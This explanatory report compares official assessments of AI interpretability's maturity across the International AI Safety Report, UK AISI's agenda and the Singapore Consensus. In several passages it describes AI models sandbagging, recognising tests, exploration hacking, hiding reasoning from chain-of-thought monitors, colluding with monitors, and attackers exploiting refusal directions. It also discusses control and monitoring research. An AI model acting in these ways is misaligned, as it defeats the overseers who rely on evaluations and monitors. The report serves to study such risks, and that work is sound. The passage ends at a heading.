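# How official scientific assessments have judged the maturity of AI interpretability research

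## What is being assessed, and who assessed it?

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model works internally and why it produces a given output. Much of this research is meant to improve safety by finding deception, dangerous capabilities or faulty reasoning that tests of a model's outputs would miss. Since 2024, three government-backed efforts, one international, one British and one convened by Singapore, have published expert judgements of how ready this research is for practical use. They cover advanced general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. In practice, this mostly means large language models.

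### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Most of these numbers are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences another. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, an automatic algorithm adjusts billions of numbers millions of times during training until the model's output matches the training data. After training, the weights stay the same from one use to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so two different questions produce different activations from the same weights.

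Developers can inspect every number in a language model, but nothing tells them what each number does. The engineers of a web search engine can point to the lines of code that produced a result and explain each one, but a language model has no such lines. Bengio and colleagues compare the current understanding of these models to that of growing brains or biological cells, not aeroplanes or power plants.

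Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to the list. In a survey that covers the field up to mid-2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the step at layer *n* in a form that simplifies to

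*h*(*n*) = *h*(*n* − 1) + attention(*n*) + MLP(*n*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the information already there. Because each layer only adds to these numbers, researchers can separate the contributions of individual components.

Researchers can know the size of a contribution without knowing what it means. Interpretation would be easier if each unit of the network, or neuron, stood for one concept, but a single neuron is often active for several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. According to the superposition hypothesis, a common explanation, the network encodes *m* features in a space of only *d* dimensions, with *m* much larger than *d*, by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. Each neuron then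 takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis rather than an established fact, partly because polysemantic neurons can also appear when features do not outnumber neurons. Whatever the cause, the meaningful units are often spread across many numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combinations to look for.

Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, avoid this difficulty but may not reveal how a model will behave outside a test. Two models can give identical test answers, one by using a general rule and the other by using a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also behave differently when the input looks like a test. Researchers try to distinguish such cases with white-box methods, which use the model's weights or activations.

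### What the techniques produce

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. For example, they might record activations during honest and dishonest answers, fit the classifier to separate the two groups, and then use it to score how likely each new answer is to be dishonest. A high score is evidence that information about honesty can be read from the activations, but the model may not use that information.

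Sparse autoencoders do not require anyone to choose a property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

*h*(*x*) ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is a direction, or feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature on the input *x*. The result is a list of features, sometimes millions of them, which people or other language models try to label. The labels are partly guesses, and a feature with a convincing label may play no part in the model's computation.

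Circuit tracing produces a graph of how information flows through the model, with features or components as nodes and the connections between them as arrows. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce a skill, such as comparing two numbers, across a set of examples. Others trace the path to one answer on one prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods explain why the model chose a specific token. This seriously limits their use in safety work, where the behaviour of concern may be a plan that unfolds over many pages of text.

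In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *cf*, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Steering can be used to control a model and to test whether a direction has any causal influence. It cannot show that the direction is the only one that matters. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse more or fewer requests may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

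Input attribution scores each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by its influence on the output. A saliency map, one common form, estimates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The map can show that an image classifier depends on the background of a photograph, for example, but not how the classifier computes its output from the image.

### Neighbouring fields with shifting boundaries

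Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to identify the internal representations and computations behind a model's behaviour. Its typical methods include sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. Barez and colleagues apply the label only to analyses that engage with a model's internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. By that standard, an ordinary probe qualifies only if researchers use the direction it found to alter the model. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) defines the field more loosely, as techniques for understanding how models function and represent concepts internally, and does not require intervention.

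Explainability refers to methods that attribute a model's output to features of its input, often to give users or auditors reasons for that output. A bank that must tell a customer why a model rejected a loan application needs this kind of explanation, but it may have little interest in which of the model's layers led to the rejection.

Another method is to read a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. This is a black-box method because it uses only the text, without access to weights or activations. It takes little effort and requires no translation from numbers into words. However, the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. For example, a model may present a logical argument for a choice that actually depended on a hint in the question.

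The official documents classify these activities differently. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a passage on explaining AI system actions covers all three: asking a model for its reasons, explanation techniques, and research on internal computations. *The Singapore Consensus* also puts all three under interpretability, along with studies of goals in AI systems and methods that trace behaviour to training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) moves chains of thought to the chapter on control and pairs mechanistic interpretability with a "cognitive science" of models, which relies on behavioural experiments. A verdict on "interpretability" in one document may therefore cover techniques that another document excludes from the term.

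### The three bodies of work

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. As host, the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report, with a secretariat at the UK AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim version appeared in May 2024, before a summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in Paris, and another in 2026.

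The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had 96 contributing experts by its own count and 100 according to the government's page. They include an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Sören Mindermann was the scientific lead and Daniel Privitera the lead writer. The report was meant to synthesise existing evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and which techniques reduce them. The experts had full discretion over the content. The report does not recommend specific policies, but its conclusion records broad expert agreement that a better understanding of how models reach their outputs should be a priority. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, so the report's verdicts on interpretability are based on earlier research.

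The second body of work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI and, in the words of *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, to "enable its governance". The government renamed it in February 2025. It has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the department released the institute's agenda on 6 May 2025.

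That agenda, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, is a work plan. The institute describes it as a snapshot of its current priorities and hopes it will attract collaborators and encourage others to fund the same research. It leaves out some of the institute's methods and objectives because they are sensitive. A work plan is different evidence from a literature review, because the institute can consider a technique promising enough to put staff on it without thinking that it works yet.

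The institute is also closer to policy than the international experts are. It lists three routes to impact: giving officials the findings they need for well-targeted policy, turning research into standards and protocols, and working with AI companies as an independent technical partner. It can therefore give its judgement of a method directly to officials, whereas Bengio and his colleagues could only publish theirs and leave the decisions to others.

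For the third effort, Singapore convened more than 100 participants from 11 countries on 26 April 2025 at an International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. A planning committee of eight, including Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Max Tegmark, had prepared a consultation draft, which participants then revised through several rounds of comment. The five writing coordinators were Tegmark, Mindermann, Stephen Casper, and two officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, Vanessa Wilfred and Wan Sie Lee. Singapore AISI (2025), the country's AI safety institute, posted a page about the resulting document on 8 May.

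*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists priorities for technical research and excludes research on AI policy. It builds on the International AI Safety Report. The organisers, the Singapore Conference on AI, describe it as a living document, and a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026 led to a revision that July. Participants came from 13 countries, and Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers. They state that the new edition is "not a policy document", and it does not advise governments on what to require of AI companies. However, they added a note that arranges the research areas by policy domain to inform research funding, standards and international coordination.

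The Consensus lists research priorities, and experts may rank a topic highly because it is close to being useful or because it is important but underdeveloped. A topic's inclusion therefore does not by itself show that it is mature. The description of the work that remains is more informative.

### Five tests of maturity

Engineers sometimes grade a technology on a formal scale, such as NASA's nine technology readiness levels. None of the three bodies of work appears to apply such a scale to interpretability. The international experts judge it in words such as "preliminary", "unreliable" and "unclear". The first Consensus describes research frontiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises topics under the headings "Updates", "Advantages" and "Challenges", which makes comparison easier. The UK institute describes each risk area by problem, method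 and future objective.

Comparing the assessments' judgments therefore requires a common standard. Maturity here means readiness for practical use, judged by the five tests below, which were developed for this report. Barez and colleagues propose a separate five-dimension framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms. The tests here also cover whether a method is worth using once such a claim holds up. They apply to a method in a particular use, since a probe that works well as a low-compute alarm may be worthless as an explanation.

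1. Is the explanation faithful? It should describe the computation that actually produced the output, and not merely a story that people find plausible. Researchers can check by intervening: if they remove or alter the part that supposedly matters, the output should change as the explanation predicts. Even a successful check can leave gaps, because other pathways may contribute to the same behaviour.

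2. Does the method scale to frontier models, the most capable systems of the day? Size is one obstacle, since the analysis costs computing power and researchers' time. Length is another. A method may run on a very large model and still explain only one token of a long task.

3. Does it beat simpler baselines? A baseline is the simpler or cheaper method that a new technique must beat to be worth using. It may be a black-box method, such as questioning the model or reading its chain of thought, or a simple white-box one. A sparse autoencoder that detects deception has to be compared with an ordinary probe for the same purpose.

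4. Does it hold up on new or adversarial cases? A direction that steers one model on one task may do nothing in another model. The adversarial version of the test is harder, because users may craft inputs to evade a monitor. Training can also undermine one: if developers reward a model for passing the monitor, the model may learn to pass without behaving any better.

5. Has it informed a real decision? Examples would be a decision to delay a release, retrain a model or accept a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. A mention of interpretability in a developer's safety documents is weak evidence. Stronger evidence would show that the findings changed the decision, or that the decision-makers relied on them for something other tests could not supply.

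## What did the International AI Safety Report conclude about interpretability?

In every edition of the International AI Safety Report, the experts concluded that developers understand little about how their models work, but their view of interpretability research, which aims to fix this, changed. In May 2024 they doubted that interpretability techniques worked on large models or could beat simpler methods. By January 2025 researchers had applied the techniques to commercial models, and the experts were asking whether the results were useful enough to affect how developers train and test AI. The summary of the 2026 edition does not assess interpretability techniques.

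### May 2024: a popular field of debated value

The series began with Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim report by 75 experts. Its table of contents has separate headings for interpreting models, analysing and editing their inner workings, and explaining their actions, while the later editions' tables of contents have no heading on interpretability. The experts put the number of academic papers on how models operate internally in the thousands, but the highlights at the front describe techniques for explaining any given output as "severely limited", and the executive summary calls the research "nascent".

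The International AI Safety Report did not settle what counts as an explanation. It used "understanding" and "explaining" interchangeably for a human-understandable account of how an AI system gets from inputs and objectives to outputs, and noted that people disagree about what such an account requires. They disagree about whether it must be in plain language or can use complex mathematics, whether it must cover how training established the decision process, and whether it must be counterfactual, meaning that it predicts what the model would have done with a different input, objective or training. The same technique could therefore meet one standard and fail another. A refused loan applicant may be satisfied with a short reason, but an engineer who wants to know whether a model will behave differently after release needs a counterfactual explanation, which is much harder to provide.

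The experts objected mainly that researchers have nothing to check an interpretation against. A researcher who proposes that a neuron represents sarcasm, for example, has no independent record of what the neuron does. Researchers had already documented several "interpretability illusions", in which a technique produces a misleading account of how a model works. Techniques for explaining a model's actions often gave conflicting results, and some failed basic checks.

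Bengio's interim report proposes judging interpretations by whether they help with some further task. By this standard, the experts found interpretability tools "not consistently competitive with simpler techniques for many tasks". They were harsher about mechanistic interpretability, which they thought had not yet been useful and competitive for practical applications. Researchers had thoroughly investigated only "toy" systems, which are very small networks that perform very simple tasks. More scalable methods were unreliable and needed major simplifying assumptions. Researchers could analyse a larger model's internal states for signs of the knowledge it contained, but this was imprecise, and evaluators did not prefer it to other tests of a model's capabilities. The experts said mechanistic interpretability could not rule out harmful or unexpected actions, but might offer a useful view of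 how safe a model is.

The International AI Safety Report credited the field with some practical results. Interpretations had helped researchers find vulnerabilities, including features that only happened to accompany the right answer in the training data, and limits to how transformers recall facts. Knowledge of a model's internals could also guide edits to its behaviour. These edits sometimes needed less data or computing power than fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), but typically had unintended side effects.

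Companies' experience gave another reason for caution. The experts cited a survey by Bhatt and colleagues of dozens of corporate uses of explainability. It found that developers used the techniques meaningfully while building models, but that the techniques rarely gave end users the transparency or justification policymakers had hoped for. Other surveys found that the makers of explanation tools rarely validated them adequately and that the tools were open to manipulation. The experts thought one of the most practical ways to make models more transparent was the much simpler step of having developers write down their engineering decisions, for example in model cards, which are standard documents that describe a model.

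The section on interpretations concludes that the techniques' potential to help in rigorous assessments of models "is debated". The experts had found problems with faithfulness, scale and advantage over baselines, which are three of the five tests of maturity set out above. The interim report's executive summary includes none of this detail, and its only judgement of the research is that it is nascent.

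### January 2025: bigger models, same headline

In the eight months before the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, several companies published work on sparse autoencoders for much larger models. The report cited OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* and Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which describes features extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some of these features corresponded to specific people and places, and others to more abstract things, such as software bugs, dissent from particular political views, or instructions for making drugs. According to the report, such features could help developers find dangerous behaviour in training data or outputs at a scale human reviewers could not manage.

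Somebody still has to examine the features, and researchers had tried to automate this with an "automated interpretability agent", an AI system that can use interpretability tools. It worked on a small scale in one preliminary study, and the International AI Safety Report found "no clear barrier to scaling up this kind of work". This may be the report's most optimistic sentence about interpretability, but it applies only to the amount of material an agent can review. It doesn't address whether the agent's labels are correct, and an agent that mislabels features would mislabel more of them at a larger scale.

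The table compares the two editions on the points where their wording can be matched.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | January 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict in the opening pages | "Severely limited"; "nascent" | Still "severely limited" and "nascent", with some progress |
| Size of model | Thorough work only on "toy" systems | Features identified in a commercial model |
| Comparison with simpler techniques | Not consistently competitive | None in the corresponding sections |
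| Value for assessing models | "Debated" | "Still unclear", with preliminary studies |
| Asking a model for its reasons | Tends to produce misleading answers | Can lead to misleading answers |
| Formal safety guarantees | Not possible with current methods | Not possible, and perhaps too difficult in principle |

The May 2024 report said that research on understanding AI systems was either confined to toy systems or unreliable and dependent on major simplifying assumptions. The January 2025 report dropped the claim about toy systems, a real concession on model size, but kept the criticism about reliability and assumptions.

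The January edition's omission of the comparison with simpler techniques is harder to interpret. The edition presents no new evidence that interpretability had matched those techniques, so the omission should not count as a favourable finding. But anyone who read only the January edition would miss one of the strongest objections in the interim report.

"Debated" implies that informed people disagree, whereas the later wording, "still unclear", implies that nobody has enough evidence. In January, the experts also set a demanding standard by asking whether interpretability would be useful enough to "substantially inform model training and testing". A method that occasionally helps an engineer find a bug would not meet it. They listed this question first among the main evidence gaps in training trustworthy models.

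### Why understanding might not bring guarantees

The January edition also argued that developers' poor understanding of their models made it harder to predict and fix problems. It also meant that computer scientists could not give even an approximate guarantee that a system would never do a particular thing.

The experts doubted that better interpretability would ever provide such guarantees by letting engineers check that no part of a model was dangerous. Because deep learning models spread information across many neurons, modern systems may be too complex for anyone to prove much about their behaviour by studying their parts. On this view, understanding models better would still help people find faults and monitor behaviour.

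Both editions mention a different route to guarantees, which its supporters call "safe by design". In the version described in January 2025, developers would write a specification of acceptable and unacceptable outcomes and build a model of cause and effect in the world. A verifier would then use that model to check whether the AI system's proposed action would lead to an unacceptable outcome. People would have to understand the specification and the world model, but not the neural network that proposed the action. Nobody had demonstrated practically useful guarantees of this kind for general-purpose AI either, and the experts listed many open questions about applying the idea to large systems.

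The value of interpretability for safety therefore depends on how much certainty developers need. A partial understanding of a model can help reduce the chance of harm when combined with other safeguards. But the experts' argument implies that steady progress in interpretability may not be enough to guarantee safety.

### Attackers, editors and monitors

The January 2025 report added that knowledge of a model's internals can help people misuse it. Since the interim report, defenders had developed methods that use the concepts represented inside image and language models to resist attacks, but these methods were not completely robust. A study had also shown that language models represent the refusal of harmful requests in a simple way, which makes it easy to exploit. The experts judged that attackers still had the advantage, because they could induce harmful behaviour with only moderate effort.

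They expected that further progress might favour defenders when a developer keeps a model's weights private, because outsiders could not use its internals. This reasoning does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Successful attacks that use a model's internals are still some of the better evidence that researchers can find mechanisms that affect its behaviour. If changing a representation of refusal stops the model from refusing, that representation plays some part in the behaviour.

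Attempts to edit models had less consistent results. Researchers had changed models' weights, individual neurons and wider patterns of activation, but the report found that these techniques generally worked only on very specific kinds of behaviour and typically had unintended side effects. A related line of work, machine unlearning, aims to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, sometimes by editing a model's inner workings. Current methods often suppressed the knowledge without removing it, so a regulator could judge a model harmless when someone could still reactivate the dangerous capability.

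In its section on monitoring deployed systems, the International AI Safety Report says that methods for explaining a model's decisions can be misleading, including by giving inaccurate or oversimplified accounts of complex behaviour. It recognises these methods as part of the "model evaluation toolbox", but says the understanding they provide is partial and depends on significant assumptions. It calls for more research to show how useful they are in practice.

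The experts were more favourable about detecting harmful behaviour, which they discussed under another heading in the same section. They noted that it is sometimes possible to detect a significant proportion of the inputs, internal states or outputs involved in activities such as assisting with dangerous tasks. A monitor that reads internal states is a white-box method, and a probe is the simplest example. The experts discussed these monitors together with content filters and did not describe them as interpretability. Their verdict that techniques for explaining outputs are "severely limited" therefore does not cover this use of a model's activations.

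Many companies give outside evaluators access only to a model's inputs and outputs, which makes interpretability research on the most advanced models difficult or impossible for outsiders. Even a mature technique would be useless to an auditor who cannot get the weights or activations. The January edition describes possible compromises, such as a secured environment in which auditors have full access but cannot take the model away. Researchers were also developing "secure enclaves", which could hide a model's parameters from the auditor and the details of the audit from the developer.

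The International AI Safety Report also connected interpretability to legal liability. When an AI system causes harm, courts may struggle to determine who is responsible, partly because even developers find the system's decisions difficult to interpret. Company secrecy also makes this harder, since developers often treat their training data and methods as commercially sensitive. Better interpretability would help with the technical problem, but companies would still need to disclose this information.

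### The studies behind the verdicts

The January edition cites several studies for each of its harshest criticisms of interpretability. The evidence shows that the techniques can fail, but it is less informative about how often they fail in large language models.

The experts cited seven references for the claim that interpretations can be misleading. One of them, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), showed that a neuron in an early language model could seem to represent one simple concept in sentences from one dataset and something different in sentences from another. Intervening on a model's activations is a stronger test than finding a plausible label for a neuron, but Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can also mislead. The output can change as predicted because the intervention activates a dormant pathway that the model does not normally use.

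The other, less direct references for the same claim include a 2018 article by Ananny and Crawford on the limits of transparency for holding algorithms accountable, and a World Privacy Forum review of AI governance tools. Both are relevant to whether explanations lead to accountability, but they are weak evidence about techniques for studying a language model's internal computations.

The experts also wrote that the techniques can fail sanity checks. The best-known study on this point is *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers. A map that explains what a classifier has learned should change greatly after this replacement, but some of the maps barely changed. This was a serious result for those methods, but it concerned input attribution for image classifiers, and the experts cited it in a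 paragraph about the internal structure of general-purpose AI. A more relevant reference is a 2024 paper on circuits in transformers by Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for how faithfully a circuit describes a model can depend heavily on seemingly minor choices in how researchers run the test.

The source cited on model editing supports the claim less well. The experts wrote that one goal of interpretability is to let researchers change a model's behaviour by modifying its weights, and that the best tools had not yet proven "useful and reliable" for this. They cited *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), a case study on social biases by Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic. It tested steering, a related technique that alters a model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. The experts also cited the study for a broader judgement about whether current methods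 can help people understand and engineer general-purpose AI, though one company's case study is narrow evidence for either statement.

A 2023 paper by Hase and colleagues, which the experts also cited, better supports the claim about weights. Researchers had developed a way to find the layers in which a language model seems to store a fact. Hase's team found that knowing these layers was almost no help in deciding which layer to edit to change the fact, even though they seemed the natural choice.

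The experts sometimes used the same papers as evidence of both weakness and progress. They cited five papers for the statement that current techniques are unreliable and require major simplifying assumptions. All five are about sparse autoencoders, and most are by the teams that developed them. Later in the January edition, the experts cited two of the five, from OpenAI and Anthropic, as examples of recent progress. The two uses are consistent, because a method can find millions of plausible features before anyone knows whether they describe the model's computation accurately. But papers that introduce a method are weak evidence for or against its reliability. Independent comparisons would be stronger evidence, and the experts had few to cite in late 2024.

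### From the chapters to the summary

The January edition opens with two pages of key findings, followed by a ten-page executive summary. The detailed passages on interpretability begin around page 170 and are spread over several sections. Many officials will have read only the opening pages, where the word "interpretability" appears twice.

The key findings of the International AI Safety Report mention interpretability in their only example of the limitations of technical methods for managing AI risks. The report states that techniques for explaining why a model produced "any given output" remain severely limited, and that researchers are making some progress. Both statements match the chapters, but explaining any given output is a very demanding standard. A technique could fail to explain most outputs and still detect a particular kind of deception, find a fault in the training data or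 help an engineer compare two versions of a model. The key findings do not explain that these are separate uses with different amounts of evidence behind them.

The summary leaves out some of the chapters' encouraging points, such as the detection of harmful behaviour from internal states and the lack of a clear barrier to automated review. It also leaves out discouraging ones, including doubt about whether interpretability could ever provide guarantees and the finding that attackers benefit from knowing a model's internals. The summary describes the field as young, limited and improving, a moderate judgement that would have been equally true of many areas of AI research.

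At one point the executive summary describes progress more favourably than the chapters do. Its list of changes since the interim report includes further progress "towards being able to explain" why a model has produced a given output. Much of the progress described in the chapters is the discovery of features that correspond to recognisable concepts, and knowing that a model has a feature for errors in code does not explain why it wrote a particular line. The conclusion, by contrast, is too pessimistic. There the experts wrote that researchers cannot produce human-understandable accounts of a model's decisions, although in the chapter on technical challenges they wrote that scientists and developers have a "minimal ability" to explain them.

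The boxes of key information omit some detail even from their own sections. The box at the start of the section on training describes the contest between attackers and defenders as "without a clear winner", but a few paragraphs later the experts wrote that attackers still have the advantage. An official who read only the boxes would get a different view of whether this research had made AI safer.

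Because both editions repeat "severely limited" and "nascent", the changes between them are also easy to miss. Someone who compared only the opening pages from May 2024 and January 2025 would conclude that little had happened apart from some unspecified progress. In its chapters, the January 2025 edition drops the objection about toy systems, removes the comparison with simpler techniques without explanation, and adds misuse to the discussion.

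### February 2026: one clause in the summary

The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on evidence published before December 2025 and on contributions from more than 100 experts. Its executive summary has only one clause on interpretability, "the inner workings of models remain poorly understood", in a list of technical reasons why AI risks are difficult to manage. The list also includes the unpredictable emergence of new capabilities and the gap between models' test results and their real-world behaviour.

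The words "interpretability" and "white-box" do not appear in the 2026 edition's executive summary, and none of the seven key developments since the previous edition concerns interpretability. The example used to illustrate the limits of technical safeguards also changed, from the difficulty of explaining outputs in the January 2025 edition to the fact that users can sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

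This loss of prominence is weak evidence that the experts had changed their minds. The opening summaries of the January 2025 edition mention interpretability twice in 12 pages. At that rate, the corresponding four pages of the 2026 edition would contain less than one mention. Bengio and colleagues had also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out subjects such as bias and privacy. The previous edition had given reducing bias as one reason for wanting to explain AI decisions. Still, officials could learn from the opening pages in 2024 and 2025 that the techniques were severely limited, whereas in 2026 they would learn that the problem persisted but not whether the techniques had improved.

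The 2026 summary also reports that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real-world use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This especially weakens black-box testing. Examining a model's internal states is an obvious complement if the methods work, but the summary does not make this connection.

The opening chapter of the 2026 edition also describes the spread of reasoning systems, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The chapter discusses this text mainly as a way to improve performance on difficult problems in mathematics, programming and science. It calls the written steps "intermediate explanations" and notes that some are irrelevant, unproductive or repetitive. It does not settle whether the steps match the computation that produces the answer. The glossary of the January 2025 edition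 presented chains of thought as a way to improve transparency as well as accuracy, although a chapter in the same edition cautioned that a model's explanations of its own decisions can be misleading.

Besides these technical problems, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the main evidence gap about how developers build general-purpose AI is a lack of public information. They noted that some secrecy may be necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but that it makes models harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study. This is especially true of systems that companies use only internally, because outsiders may not have access even to their outputs.

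## What did the UK AI Security Institute think interpretability was ready to do?

In its May 2025 research agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set tasks for interpretability that suggest it thought simple probes were worth testing against other methods straight away and more ambitious uses were open research problems. The agenda does not say how mature the institute considered the field, and none of the tasks implies that anyone could already rely on interpretability to decide whether a model is safe. In May 2026, the institute's researchers published an explicit judgement close to this inferred one.

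### Small roles in a large agenda

The agenda covers 11 research areas, from cyber misuse to alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Interpretability comes up in three of them as a possible tool for some other purpose, but it is not an area of its own.

| Task | Area of the agenda | How the institute describes the work |
|---|---|---|
| Use probes to reveal deception or hidden ability | Autonomous systems | Under investigation |
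| Add probes or steering to the safeguards around an AI system | Control | A potential future technique |
| Check that a model explores enough during training | Alignment | An application the team is "excited about" |
| Find inputs that would make a model misbehave | Alignment | A targeted problem for white-box methods |

Two months earlier, in March 2025, AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* had given interpretability a more prominent place. It named three problems that alignment methods must together solve, including "interpretability for worst-case guarantees". If training keeps a model's error rate below one in a thousand, the model could still make almost a thousand errors over a million answers. Most may do little harm if they fall at random, but a capable model with goals of its own might concentrate its errors on the questions where they would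 do the most damage. The institute wanted a way to rule out that pattern.

The May agenda repeats the concern about worst cases but replaces this goal with narrower tasks. The institute may have lowered its expectations of interpretability, or it may only have broken a large problem into parts that researchers could start on. The second explanation fits its alignment team's practice of dividing proposals into small problems and looking for specialists to solve them.

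### Probes as detectors of hidden ability

The task closest to practical use concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. If a model hides a dangerous ability during testing, its developer could release it without the necessary safeguards. The AI Security Institute says it is particularly concerned about this. It planned tests for three versions of the problem, in which a model misbehaves only when it recognises a test, only after a certain date, or only very rarely.

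Rare misbehaviour shows why testing outputs may not be enough. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* test runs all look normal is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000 and the evaluators run 1,000 tests, this comes to about 90%. They would probably see nothing wrong, yet the model would misbehave about 100 times in a million requests after release.

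The institute was investigating white-box methods for sandbagging, and its example was a linear probe, the simplest kind. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Training the probe sets the values of *w* and *b*. Since the model has already computed the activations *h*, running the probe takes very little extra computation compared with having a second language model read everything the first one writes. This is presumably part of why the institute thought probes might deal with sandbagging more efficiently, more effectively, or both.

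A probe can help with rare misbehaviour only if the model's activations contain some sign of the hidden intention on the runs where the model behaves well. The agenda describes probes for deception and truthfulness as something that "may" address the risk, and presents no results.

The agenda also mentions probes in its section on control, which means using monitoring and restrictions to prevent an AI system from causing harm even if it is trying to. The institute said frontier developers had only minimal control measures in place. It planned to develop new ones and test them in ControlArena, a set of simulated work environments modelled on developers' code and infrastructure. It listed groups of monitors, layers of auditing, and white-box techniques such as linear probes as possible future measures. It also listed steering as a possible way to stop AI systems from colluding, for example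 when one model is supposed to monitor another.

### Comparisons with cheaper and simpler methods

The institute investigated black-box methods for detecting sandbagging at the same time. These included reading a model's chain of thought for signs that the model has recognised a test, identifying lies from its answers alone, and using game theory. The institute calls it "essential to compare" white-box methods with black-box and grey-box ones, because each may have advantages in different situations. It does not define grey-box methods, but the term usually means methods with partial access to a model, such as access to the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

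This requirement turns the third test of maturity, advantage over baselines, into a research plan. The international experts had made this comparison in their interim report but left it out of the next edition. The institute did not say whether it expected interpretability to outperform the baselines. It treated this as a question to settle by experiment, with an answer that could vary from case to case.

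Its discussion of chains of thought suggests that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may be hard to beat while that text is readable and matches the model's real reasons. The institute wanted to prepare for a future in which this text is missing or impossible to interpret. A model might reason in its activations without writing the reasoning down, which researchers call latent reasoning, or it might hide information in ordinary-looking text. In either case, a white-box method could be worth using even if it performs worse than today's chain-of-thought monitors, because those monitors would no longer work.

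Comparisons on current models can therefore go out of date. If a probe performs worse than a chain-of-thought monitor in 2025, that is a reason to use the monitor that year, but it is weak evidence against developing probes for later models.

### Checking that a model has tried everything

The day after the agenda came out, AISI published a more detailed account of its alignment work, *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025). The team starts from a proposed method for aligning a model and sketches the safety case a developer would need to make for it. Wherever the argument lacks support, the team tries to state the gap as a separate problem. It then looks for experts to pay to work on that problem, in fields such as theoretical computer science.

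The team began with honesty because a dishonest system could hide what its developers most need to know. Its main example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue over a question under rules intended to make honest, accurate answers the winning strategy. Debate is meant to help people supervise work too complex for them to judge directly, a goal known as scalable oversight.

For debate and similar methods, the team wanted what it called asymptotic guarantees. These are mathematical proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if its training has enough resources and runs to completion. The team thought that experiments on current models were too weak as evidence about future ones, and that full mathematical verification was probably too hard. An asymptotic guarantee lies between the two, but it is useful only with evidence that training has run to completion.

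A developer cannot get that evidence from training scores alone. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. If the model never tries an action, training cannot strengthen it, and the scores may level off as if the model had found the best strategy. A model could even avoid certain actions on purpose to control what it learns, which is called exploration hacking.

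The alignment team thought that preventing this would probably require "some whitebox understanding". It described mechanistic interpretability as a popular route to this, but wrote that it was "unclear" whether the approach would scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models. This is the closest the institute came to an explicit verdict in what it published in May 2025, and it covers only scale, the second test of maturity, for one demanding use.

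The main agenda does not include this warning. In it, the institute wrote that it was excited about applying both learning theory and interpretability to the problem of exploration. The alignment team's account presents learning theory, the mathematical study of what training can achieve, as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Learning theory also has a weakness. Its standard results cover only convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and training a neural network is not a convex problem. The team was optimistic about singular learning theory, a branch that describes neural networks more closely. An official who read only the main agenda would not have learned that the institute's specialists had doubts about interpretability here and were also backing an alternative.

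### Eliciting bad contexts

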